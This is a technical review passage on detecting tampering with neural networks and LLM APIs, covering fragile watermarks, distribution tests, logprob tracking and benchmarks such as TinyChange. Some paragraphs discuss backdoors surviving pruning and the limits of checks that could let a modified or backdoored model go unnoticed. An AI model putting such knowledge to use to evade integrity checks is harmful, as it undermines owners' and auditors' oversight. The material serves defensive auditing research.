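Most of the field thinks compression should count as tampering. He and colleagues want customers to be able to detect "arbitrary changes" to their models. Bai and colleagues list compression among the tampering attacks, as do Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) in *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification*. On this view, a customer who pays for one model and gets another has been cheated, whatever the host's reasons for the change.

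Yuan and colleagues argue that regular processing doesn't affect a model's function, while malicious tampering does serious damage. Zhao and colleagues complain that existing methods are too sensitive to tell a normal update from an attack. By contrast, *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* aims to detect any modification, "malicious or unintentional", even though Zhaoxia Yin co-wrote both it and the two papers by Yuan and colleagues.

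Tolerating routine changes is practical because people ignore alarms that are nearly always harmless. If a company's models undergo 100 routine changes and one attack a year, a check that reports everything raises 101 alarms, of which one matters. A semi-fragile check that reports 5% of routine changes and 95% of attacks raises about six, few enough that somebody might investigate them, and the attack is probably among them.

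An owner who knows which compressed versions the host may use can avoid most of those alarms another way, by making the versions in advance and recording each one's answers to its own test inputs. The verifier then accepts a model that exactly matches any approved version and reports everything else. This leaves no tolerance for an attacker to exploit, but it works only if the owner can reproduce the host's compression. Semi-fragile watermarks make more sense for openly published models, which strangers compress in ways the owner can't foresee.

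### Quantization, a safety update and a pruned backdoor

Quantization is routine processing, but it can change some of a model's answers. He and colleagues' compressed classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, yet changed the label of about one in 28 ordinary pictures. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* presents Dflare, a tool that helps developers find inputs on which a compressed model and its original disagree before release. Users who rely on individual answers, such as hospitals, have good reason to want to know about such changes. Rather than treat all quantization as benign, an owner could therefore set a limit on its effect, for example that no more than 1% of ordinary labels may change. Experimenters can test such a limit, and it would apply equally to pruning and fine-tuning.

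A safety update is harder to classify, because whether it counts as tampering depends on the owner's permission. Suppose a host retrains a face recognition model to forget one person's photographs at that person's request. The weights could be identical whether or not the owner approved the change, so no test input can reveal whether it was approved. *SDBF* counts such unlearning as tampering, and one sensitive sample detected it only 43.1% of the time, about half the rate for quantization. A check relaxed enough to ignore quantization would probably ignore unlearning too, even when it removed something the owner wanted to keep. A fully fragile watermark handles approved updates better, because the owner can announce the update and issue new test inputs. An alarm after that means someone has changed the model without approval.

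The third case is a backdoor followed by pruning. A check that reports every change will raise an alarm, but the host can truthfully say that it pruned the model, and the owner may not investigate further. A semi-fragile check would be more useful here if its test inputs were sensitive to the backdoor but not to the pruning.

Pruning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *X-Mark* (2026) marks medical image datasets so that any model trained on them responds to a hidden trigger, which is technically a backdoor with a legitimate purpose. In its experiments, pruning up to 98% of the last convolutional layer gradually reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images but left its response to the trigger unchanged. With other backdoors, pruning followed by fine-tuning has removed the response almost completely. Experimenters should therefore test whether the trigger still works after pruning before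 labeling a model harmful. They should also compare each model with one that never had a backdoor and was pruned at the same rate, since otherwise the tampering check may only be detecting the pruning.

### Two error rates

Most tests of fragile watermarks use modified models and perhaps the original. A test of a semi-fragile watermark needs two labelled sets of modified models, one benign and one harmful, and an error rate for each. The benign alarm rate is the share of benign variants that the check flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful variants that it fails to flag. The false alarm rate is different because it covers only unmodified models. A check can therefore flag every routinely compressed model and still meet He and colleagues' guarantee of zero false positives.

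Suppose an experimenter makes 100 benign variants of a model, half pruned and half quantized, and 100 harmful ones with working backdoors. The check uses 20 test inputs. The table gives invented but plausible results for different alarm rules.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Benign variants reported | Harmful variants missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any changed bit (a hash) | 100 | 0 |
| 2 or more flips | 40 | 2 |
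| 5 or more flips | 15 | 10 |
| 10 or more flips | 3 | 40 |
| Never | 0 | 100 |

Neither the detection rate nor the tolerance rate is informative on its own. A paper that tested only the harmful variants could report a 98% detection rate for the two-flip rule without showing that the rule also raises an alarm on 40% of routine changes. The hash has the highest detection rate in the table, although it can't distinguish harmful variants from routine changes at all. A check that never raises an alarm would have a tolerance rate of 100% but would detect no tampering.

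The AUC has the same weakness if the experimenter compares harmful variants with unmodified copies instead of benign variants. In this example, the AUC is about 0.93 against benign variants, but it would be at least 0.99 against unmodified copies, which never flip a label.

Both error rates also depend on which models are in the benign and harmful sets. If all 15 benign alarms under the five-flip rule came from quantized models, the false-alarm rate would be 30% for quantization and zero for pruning. An experimenter who tested only pruned models would then have found no false alarms. A harmful set of heavily retrained models would hide a failure to detect backdoors inserted by light fine-tuning. Experimenters should therefore report results separately for each kind and strength of modification.

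The variants need to be separately made models. Even with 100 of them, 15 alarms are compatible with a true alarm rate anywhere from about 9% to 23%. The experimenter should also choose a and the alarm threshold using different variants from those used for the reported rates. Otherwise the results will measure how well the settings fit known modifications, but an owner needs to know how well they work on new ones.

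## Networks that generate images or text

When a network generates images or text, the tester has to decide how large a difference in output counts as a change, and that choice affects both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, so the tester can count how many labels a modification changes. An image generator returns tens of thousands of numbers, and almost any change to its weights moves some of them slightly. A language model usually samples its text at random, so even an unmodified model gives different replies to the same prompt.

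### A trigger that should produce a green picture

*Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* deals with the problem by teaching the network an answer so unusual that its loss is obvious. Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues train a network to reproduce any ordinary picture. If the picture has a small purple square in its top left corner (the trigger), the network should return a plain green picture instead. Training minimises

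L = MSE(x, x̂) + α · MSE(w, x̂ₜ),

where MSE is the mean squared error between pixels, x is an ordinary picture, x̂ is the network's copy of it, w is the green picture and x̂ₜ is the output for a picture with the trigger. The weight α sets how much the watermark matters. To check the model later, the owner sends pictures with the trigger and looks for green.

The paper defines a successful fragile watermark by three conditions. *Fidelity* means the watermark doesn't noticeably harm the network's normal work. *Retrievability* means the trigger reliably produces the expected response before anyone modifies the model. *Fragility* means any modification corrupts or removes that response. Retrievability is a useful addition because, without it, a network that responded to the trigger with random noise would count as perfectly fragile.

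The fidelity condition requires the errors with and without the watermark to differ by less than 0.02. This is very loose, since the UNet network copied CIFAR-10 pictures with an error of 0.0001, which could have been 200 times larger and still passed. In the main experiment, no error rose by more than 0.0005. For the other two conditions, Robinette and colleagues compare the output with the expected picture using normalised cross-correlation (NCC), which is 1 for identical pictures, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The watermark is retrievable if the NCC is above 0.95 before the modification, and fragile if it is below 0.95 afterwards.

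The experiments covered seven networks on three image datasets. The modifications were fine-tuning for one epoch, fine-tuning for five, and training the network to give a new response to a new trigger. Some of the ImageNet results are below.

| Network | NCC before | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After a new trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LRASPP | 1.00 | −0.55 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
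| DeepLabV3 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Either robust baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fragile watermark broke every time by a wide margin. Of its 63 results, 59 were between −0.06 and 0.06, and the highest was 0.55.

The comparison with the baselines is less informative. Both come from a robust method, meant to survive modification, that uses one network to hide a watermark in a picture and another to reveal it. In one of the baselines, the hiding network processes the target network's output, so fine-tuning the target doesn't change the part that adds the watermark. The 94% improvement over the baselines claimed in the abstract is therefore a comparison between methods with opposite aims. A better baseline would have been the change in the network's output on ordinary pictures.

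The modifications were probably large. If Robinette and colleagues kept their training batch size of 32, one epoch on CIFAR-10 took more than 1,500 steps. A second experiment is closer to a test of sensitivity, because it had only 311 training images and an epoch would have taken about ten steps. It used the same seven networks for segmentation (labelling each pixel), to mark the optic disc in photographs of the eye. The watermark still failed the 0.95 test every time, but PSPNet's NCC was 0.73 after one epoch and 0.64 after five. The fidelity results for this task look odd, because all seven networks have the same accuracy with and without the watermark to four decimal places, and separately trained networks would hardly ever agree so closely.

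### How the threshold affects the result

The threshold is easy to choose when the response is the green picture, but harder for other responses. Robinette and colleagues also trained networks to respond to the trigger with a coloured patch. After fine-tuning, the NCC fell only to about 0.6 for four networks and 0.87 for the other three, presumably because the rest of the picture still matched. All seven passed the fragility test at a threshold of 0.95, but the three at 0.87 would have failed at 0.85.

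A lower threshold would have helped with another response, a picture of a flower. Four of the seven unmodified networks reproduced the flower with an NCC between 0.90 and 0.94, so they failed retrievability, and an owner using the 0.95 threshold would have raised a false alarm on each. Robinette and colleagues chose 0.95 to resemble earlier work on image watermarks. An owner could instead measure how well the intact network reproduces the response and set the threshold just below that.

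The experiments don't include pruning or quantization, and the watermark may survive both. The network is trained to respond strongly to the trigger, as in a backdoor attack. Fine-tuning on pictures without the trigger can erase that response, but pruning and quantization involve no new training data. In the *X-Mark* experiments on medical classifiers, pruning left the response to a trigger unchanged even as accuracy fell. A fragile watermark that works like a backdoor might therefore fail to detect the changes a host most commonly makes.

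All seven networks were designed for segmentation, although the paper's title refers to image transformation networks and its abstract extends the claim to image generation. None is a diffusion model, which generates new pictures from noise. Because the noise differs each time, the owner of a diffusion model would have to fix it or compare sets of pictures, much as the owner of a language model compares sets of replies.

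### Sensitive prompts for language models

Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting (ESF), published in Findings of ACL 2025, adapts test inputs to language models. It optimises prompts so that the model's output at selected token positions responds strongly to changes in the weights, then chooses a set of prompts that together cover as many changes as possible, much as the MANC procedure does for images. To allow for randomness, it checks whether a reply is one that the original model could give. The experiments covered fine-tuning, compression and backdoors, and the reported detection rate was above 99% with five prompts.

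A check based on sets can raise false alarms and miss real modifications. Suppose the original model continues a prompt with "red" 60% of the time, "blue" 39.9% of the time and "green" 0.1% of the time. An owner who records 100 replies has a 90% chance of never seeing "green", and a later "green" from the intact model would then cause a false alarm. A modification that changes the split between "red" and "blue" to 50–50 produces no new word, so the check can't detect it.

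Regularized Entropy-Sensitive Fingerprinting (RESF), presented at EMNLP in 2025, also compares reply frequencies. It chooses prompts whose output entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, changes quickly with the weights. It also limits the entropy, because very uncertain outputs make false alarms more likely. It first checks for unexpected replies, then tests whether the reply frequencies fit the original model. RESF reportedly detected up to almost 99% of modifications under difficult conditions such as light LoRA fine-tuning, again with five prompts.

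The limit on entropy reflects a difference between text generators and image classifiers. When a classifier is tied between two labels for an image, modifying the model changes the label about half the time, and a single query reveals the change. A text generator tied between two answers to a prompt gives both answers before and after the modification, and only their frequencies change. To tell a 50% frequency from a 55% one, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, the owner needs about 780 replies. Reporting that a check uses five prompts therefore gives little indication of how many queries it needs, unless the paper also gives the number of replies per prompt.

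### Comparing two samples of text

An auditor can collect many ordinary replies and test whether they come from the expected model, instead of searching for sensitive prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. One sample comes from a trusted reference, such as a local copy of a model with published weights, and the other from the endpoint, the address at which a provider serves the model. The auditor fixes the false alarm rate in advance, usually at 5%. The test's power is its detection rate at that setting.

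The test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether replies resemble others from their own source more than they resemble replies from the other source. If k(y, y′) is the similarity of two replies,

MMD = average k within the reference + average k within the endpoint − 2 × average k between them.

The version that worked best counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose the reference returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint returns "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". The two replies from each source agree in two positions. The four pairs from different sources agree in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

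To judge whether 2 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the four replies between the two sources and recalculate. The only two other ways to divide them into pairs both give −1. The real division gives the highest of the three values, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so the auditor needs more replies.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with replies of up to 50 tokens. They compared five full-precision Llama and Mistral models with four altered versions of each: 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit copies, and one that added a statistical watermark to its text. With an average of ten replies per prompt, or 250 in all, the median detection rate was 77.4%.

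The median does not reflect how much worse the test was at detecting 16-bit copies than at detecting the other three versions. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so it would be the same if the test had never detected a 16-bit copy. The median also combines results for quantization and text watermarking, even though text watermarking changes how the host chooses tokens, not the weights.

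Even light fine-tuning was often detectable. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the test detected the change more than half the time after a single epoch of 42 steps. It did so even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia. An auditor therefore may not need prompts on the same subject as the host's training data.

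In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per endpoint, and found that 11 produced text with a different distribution from that of Meta's published weights. At a false alarm rate of 5%, one or two would be expected to be flagged by chance. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference. The provider may have changed the weights, added a watermark or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly.

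*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that a pass doesn't certify that a provider serves the right model, because the test covers only the sampled replies. The paper applies the test to eight model configurations from three "shadow APIs", which sell access under the names of official models. The test flags one provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both mathematics and science questions.

### Audits of 8-bit copies

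Later work found 8-bit copies harder to detect than the median of 77.4% suggests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) evaluated several kinds of audit on quantized models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They first trained four text classifiers to distinguish an original model's replies from those of an 8-bit copy, using 10,000 training samples from each version. They tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each in two 8-bit formats, FP8 (floating-point numbers) and INT8 (integers). Accuracy across the 32 combinations ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Similar classifiers had earlier distinguished entirely different models about 98% of the time.

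Accuracy on standard tests wasn't much more useful. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its FP8 copy 77.84%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher than the original (33.21% compared with 29.55%). Llama-3-8B had a larger drop on mathematics, from 20.43% to 15.24%, but an auditor who ran each test once would have struggled to distinguish most of the differences from random variation.

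Cai and colleagues also repeated the MMD test with the same kind of prompts and reply length as Gao and colleagues. For smaller models, its detection rate for INT8 copies stayed below 20% and was often close to 5%, which is no better than chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, which was an average over models that included two with 70 billion parameters. The test detected INT8 copies of larger models more often, but its detection rate fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the replies came from the copy. An audit should therefore specify whether it assumes that every reply comes from the same model.

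Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several API services using greedy decoding, in which the host always picks the most likely token. The same model should then always give the same reply, but no service's replies all matched those from the researchers' own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They attribute this to software differences and inexact calculations on graphics processors. Logprobs gave a stronger signal of modification but also varied with hardware and software. Raising an alarm at a single mismatch, as is usual for image classifiers, would therefore cause many false alarms for language models.

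Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware a stronger option. A processor with a secure area can certify which weights it has loaded, which amounts to a hash check that the host can't easily fake. In their test, this reduced the number of tokens generated per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. Unlike the statistical tests, trusted hardware requires the provider's cooperation.

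### Where a reply ranks

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses the auditor's local copy more heavily to reduce the number of API queries. For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the API and 100 from the local copy, then scores each reply by how predictable its tokens are. For example, a three-token reply made up of the local model's first, first and fourth choices scores the average of the natural logarithms of 1, 1 and 4, or about 0.46.

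The auditor then finds where the API's reply ranks among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. When both models are the same, the ranks over many prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If quantization makes the API's model choose unlikely tokens more often, the ranks tend to cluster near 1. The auditor uses the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, to decide whether the ranks are too uneven to be chance.

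Zhu, Ye and colleagues compared this test with MMD and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on the same scores. Each test used 100 API replies per check. They varied the share of replies that came from the modified model from 0 to 100%, plotted the detection rate against that share and reported the area under the curve as the "power AUC". This differs from the AUC used elsewhere for alarm scores. A test that raises an alarm 5% of the time regardless of the share has a power AUC of 0.05, not 0.5.

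| Model and precision | Rank-based test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

For the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, the rank-based test performs exactly at chance. The KS results are below chance, which means that the KS test raises far fewer false alarms than the permitted 5%. Its threshold is too strict, so some of its apparent weakness comes from calibration. The rank-based test is clearly better than MMD on 4-bit Gemma, but the two are close on 4-bit Llama, and MMD is slightly better on 8-bit Llama.

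The choice of prompts also affects the results. When the prompts were requests for computer code instead of general conversation, the rank-based test's result for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.392 to 0.136, below MMD's 0.170. With mathematics problems as prompts, the rank-based test's result for 8-bit Llama rose from 0.132 to 0.253.

Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two models on 500 harmless examples and, separately, on 500 harmful ones, with the same settings. Many backdoor experiments lack this comparison. The rank-based test detected changes within the first epoch, about 16 steps, and did better than the other tests on both kinds of data. These results support using the test to detect fine-tuning in general, not just harmful fine-tuning.

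They also measured false alarms by running the same model on two kinds of graphics card. The rank-based test reported a difference 6% to 9% of the time and MMD 8% to 14% of the time, although both had a nominal rate of 5%. When they tested Mistral on Hugging Face's service, MMD reported a difference every time because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%.

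For commercial services, Zhu and colleagues count a difference as significant only if a test detects it in more than half of the repeated trials. The Gemma model served by Nebius passed under this rule, with detection rates of 31% for the rank-based test and 43% for MMD. In the hardware control, which changed the graphics card, the rates were only 6% and 8%. The service therefore probably did differ in some way, and a rule based on the control would have flagged it.

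### Asking for random numbers

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses prompts that ask for random numbers. Language models are bad at this in characteristic ways, which can include favouring certain digits or alternating between 0 and 1 too often. The paper's audit, IRIS, trains a classifier on features such as symbol frequencies and run lengths. A reply counts as a "tell" if it is more unusual than about 95% of the reference model's replies, and an endpoint that produces too many tells is suspicious.

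IRIS compared a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with the 16-bit version as the reference, and whether it detected the copy depended on the prompt. The table gives the share of single replies that were tells.

| Prompt | All features | Without length and format | Two runs of the 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random zeros and ones | 42% | 37% | 3% |
| One random integer from 1 to 100 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

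The last two columns make the experiment well controlled. In the control, which uses the same reduced features as the column before it, two runs of the same model rarely look different. Removing length and format shows that the few detectable differences from the integer prompt came from the form of the reply, not the choice of number. The integer prompt also yields only one choice per reply, whereas a sequence of 16 bits shows how each choice depends on the earlier ones.

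Detection improved with model size. In a new set of replies to the 16-bit prompt, again without length and format, tells made up 35% of replies from the 4-bit copy at 0.6 billion parameters, 74% at 1.7 billion and 100% at 4 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more distinctive habits, which quantization disturbs more visibly. But all three models belong to one family, and each version gave only 100 replies. In the rank-based experiments, 4-bit Gemma with 9 billion parameters was harder to detect than 4-bit Llama with 3 billion, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

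Zhang and colleagues calculate that 82 queries would reveal a host that sends a tenth of its requests to the 0.6-billion-parameter 4-bit copy. This estimate is too low because their formula gives the number of queries needed to see at least one tell from the copy and ignores tells from the intact model. If 3% of the intact model's replies are tells, 82 queries to an honest host would have a 92% chance of producing at least one. The auditor therefore has to wait for more tells, which takes more queries when the host sends a smaller share of its requests to the copy.

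If the host serves only the 4-bit copy, the check needs far fewer queries. If 37% of the copy's replies are tells, compared with 5% for the intact model, an auditor who sends 20 queries and raises the alarm at four or more tells would detect the copy 97% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. With a suitable prompt, a small number of text replies is therefore enough to detect this modification, even without logprobs.

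IRIS also compared different providers of the same open models and distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of endpoints. Some providers advertised different precisions, but two endpoints that both advertised FP8 were perfectly distinguishable, so other software differences can matter just as much. The result therefore doesn't show that IRIS detected quantization. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that provider and precision vary together in another of their comparisons. They also reported the result for whichever of two prompts separated each pair better, which makes a false alarm more likely than testing one prompt chosen in advance.

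### What language models add to the tests of quantization

The tests of image classifiers described above use 8-bit copies, and their results range from weak to almost perfect detection. Language-model experiments vary the precision, which shows where detection begins to fail. The rank-based test detected the 4-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma but not the 8-bit copies. Testing only 4-bit copies would have missed this limit, and testing only 8-bit copies might have led to the conclusion that the test couldn't detect quantization at all.

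The original model's precision also matters. *Model Equality Testing* included a 16-bit model among its modified versions, while IRIS used one as the reference. "Detects 4-bit quantization" therefore describes different changes depending on whether the original stored its weights in 32 or 16 bits. The quantization method can matter too, since INT8 and FP8 use the same number of bits but round the weights differently.

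Two results for 8-bit copies of Llama-3-70B show how much the rest of the set-up matters. Cai and colleagues' text classifiers did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues, using replies that Gao and colleagues had published, separated the 8-bit (INT8) copy from the 16-bit version with an AUC of 0.99. The two tests used different prompts and different temperatures, 0.6 for Cai and colleagues and 1 for Zhang and colleagues. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The AUC of 0.99 may also be less precise than it looks, because the same analysis gave 0.37 for the 16-bit and 32-bit versions, which should be almost indistinguishable and so give about 0.5.

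Sampling explains part of the difference between language models and image classifiers. In the *VerIDeep* experiments, 8-bit compression changed the label of about one ordinary picture in 28. The uncompressed classifier always gave the same picture the same label, so testing 100 pictures would reveal the compression with about 97% probability. If quantization changed one language-model reply in 28, the auditor couldn't tell which reply had changed, because the original model's replies also vary. The only evidence would be a slight shift in how often each reply appears, which 100 replies might not reveal. The detection rate for an 8-bit language model could therefore be low even if quantization changed it as much as an image classifier.

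Greedy decoding would remove this randomness, and a prompt that produces a near-tie would then act like an image on a classifier's decision boundary. Some later work uses "border inputs" based on this idea. But the mismatched replies that Cai and colleagues found show that hardware and software differences remain under greedy decoding, so near-ties carry the same risk of false alarms in language models as in image classifiers.

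## TinyChange: language models modified in graded steps

The tests of 4-bit and 8-bit copies showed where detection begins to fail, but quantization offers only a few levels. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced TinyChange, a benchmark that uses modifications an experimenter can make as small as needed. It produces 58 variants of a language model, with changes ranging from those that barely alter the weights to those that destroy the model.

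### The 58 variants

Timothée Chauvin and three co-workers made 290 TinyChange variants of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Phi-3 Mini, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1). Each level of a modification is twice as strong as the one before. A 2026 follow-up used wider ranges.

| Modification | Range in 2025 | Variants per model | Range in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps | 10 | 1 to 4,096 steps |
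| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps | 10 | 1 to 4,096 steps |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 2⁻¹⁰ (0.1%) to all of them | 11 | from 2⁻²⁰ |
| Pruning random weights | 2⁻¹⁰ (0.1%) to all of them | 11 | from 2⁻²⁰ |
| Gaussian noise on every weight | standard deviation 2⁻¹⁵ (0.00003) to 1 | 16 | from 2⁻³⁰ |

Each fine-tuning step uses one GPT-4 conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Most of the models train only on GPT-4's replies. These resemble the text the models already produce, so the changes should be small and hard to detect.

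The pruning results show why a graded scale is better than a few chosen variants. The team counted an AUC of 0.9 as good performance and looked for the smallest modification at which each of three methods reached it. Model Equality Testing, the comparison of reply samples described above, needed half the weights to be removed. A method based on multiple-choice questions needed one weight in 16, and logprob tracking, the team's own method, needed one in 1,024 or fewer. Testing only with half the weights removed would have suggested that all three methods work, while testing only with one in 1,024 removed would have suggested that just logprob tracking does. The graded scale also shows that logprob tracking performs well on modifications at least 512 times smaller than Model Equality Testing needs.

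A scale also lets an auditor choose a method by the smallest change they need to detect. A hospital that has validated a model may want to detect even a single training step, while a hobbyist may only care whether the model has been replaced with a different one.

### Tracking logprobs

In logprob tracking, the auditor repeatedly sends the same short prompt, which can be just the letter "x", and requests one token of output each time. Each reply includes the logprobs of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them. The auditor compares two sets of N replies, for example one from last week and one from today.

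For each token i, let ā₁ᵢ be its average logprob in the first set and ā₂ᵢ its average in the second. The test statistic is the average distance between the two over all n tokens that appear in either set:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|.

Suppose the first set gives "cat" logprobs of −0.65 and −0.66 and "dog" −0.74 and −0.73. The second gives "cat" −0.68 and −0.69 and "dog" −0.71 and −0.70. Each token's average has moved by 0.03, so S is 0.03. If a token is missing from the list the API returns, the auditor gives it the lowest logprob in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.

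The auditor uses a permutation test to decide whether 0.03 is more than chance, shuffling the replies between the two sets as in the Model Equality Testing example. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one. If the model hasn't changed, a p-value below 5% should occur about 5% of the time.

This argument assumes that the replies are interchangeable when the model is intact. That assumption can fail if the auditor collects one set of replies at night and the other in the afternoon, because server load may affect the logprobs.

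### Why an intact model gives varying logprobs

The logprobs an unmodified model returns for the same prompt vary in practice, even though they are computed before a token is randomly chosen. Over two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's logprobs for the prompt "x" fluctuated around their averages.

The cause is rounding. Language models often compute in bfloat16 (BF16), which keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a processor adds 1 to 256, the result rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Processors usually compute long sums in a more precise format, but the order still affects the last digits.

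A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor does its sums. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cites work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who traced the variation on a single machine to this effect and proposed calculations that don't depend on batch size. Providers also send successive requests to different kinds of graphics card or run different software versions, which adds variation.

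The benchmark reproduces the effect of batching by mixing 16 test prompts with 48 random ones, shuffling them and running them together, 10,000 times for every model and variant. This is a more realistic test of false alarms than the single-machine tests of image classifiers. It doesn't include differences between graphics cards, which caused too many false alarms for both tests in the rank-based experiments described above.

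### Accuracy and cost

The team compared each original model with itself 1,000 times and each variant with its original 1,000 times. Each comparison used ten replies per prompt from each side.

| Method | AUC over all variants | 95% interval | Cost of hourly monitoring, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
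| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking clearly beat Model Equality Testing. Its lead over the algebra questions is small compared with the intervals, which are wide because there were only five models. The difference in cost is much more certain. Longer prompts hardly helped, and the longest, at 33 tokens, raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, one request an hour costs $0.14. A complete test with 20 new requests every hour would cost about $2.84. The other two costs follow the same convention, so the ratios between the methods are right. But an auditor who pays only $0.14 has to build each test from old replies and may wait most of a day before enough of them come from the modified model.

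The overall AUC depends on the range of modifications as well as on the method. Any check should detect a model with all its weights set to zero, so adding such variants raises every method's average. Adding variants nearly identical to the original lowers it. The AUC at each level is therefore more useful than the average.

### Hourly tests and false alarms

An auditor who tests an endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. At the usual false alarm rate of 5%, an endpoint that never changes would cause about 438 false alarms, more than one a day. The 189 endpoints that the team monitored would cause about 83,000.

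To keep false alarms to at most one a year from each endpoint, the auditor needs a false alarm rate of about 0.01% per test. The AUC is a poor guide to performance at that rate because it averages over all false alarm rates, including unacceptably high ones. The benchmark can't measure that performance directly either. With 1,000 comparisons of a model with itself, the smallest nonzero rate it can measure is 0.1%, or about nine false alarms a year.

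The permutation test is also limited because twenty replies can be split into two sets of ten in only 92,378 ways, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.001%. That is low enough for one endpoint, but would still allow about 18 false alarms a year across 189 endpoints. Larger sets remove this limit.

Another solution is to wait for several alarms in a row. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, two consecutive false alarms would occur about 22 times a year, and three about once. These figures assume that every test uses new replies. If consecutive tests share most of their replies, one unusual batch can set off all three alarms.

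### The 37 suspected changes

The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they compared the latest day's 24 replies with the previous day's. They reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, rather than using p-values. Comparing whole days should cancel out any daily cycle in traffic.

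This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Fireworks had nine across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

Nobody has confirmed what happened in these cases. The team wrote to four providers about some of them. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which the team attributes to a superficial change in the tokenizer (the component that converts between text and tokens). That change probably didn't involve the weights. Two other changes occurred on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so the 37 may include the same event twice.

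The false alarm rate of the 12-standard-deviation rule is also unknown. The team could have estimated it by hosting their own unmodified model on rented servers and monitoring it for the same four months.

The rule is much less sensitive than the method's benchmark results suggest. An S of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The shift in the cat and dog example was 0.03, more than 30 times too small to raise an alarm. The lack of alarms at OpenAI therefore suggests that the endpoints the team watched didn't change much, but fine-tuning of the kind in the benchmark could easily have gone unnoticed.

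### Inputs with two possible answers

Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, ICML 2026) extended the approach to endpoints that return only text. Its method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely output, much like images on a classifier's decision boundary.

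At normal temperatures, a small modification barely shifts the frequencies of the tied answers, but lowering the temperature magnifies the shift. Suppose two tokens have logits that differ by m. At temperature τ, the model chooses the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/τ)).

If a modification changes the gap m by a small amount δ, then p changes by about δ·p(1 − p)/τ. Random sampling gives a single reply a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

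SNR = δ · √(p(1 − p)) / τ.

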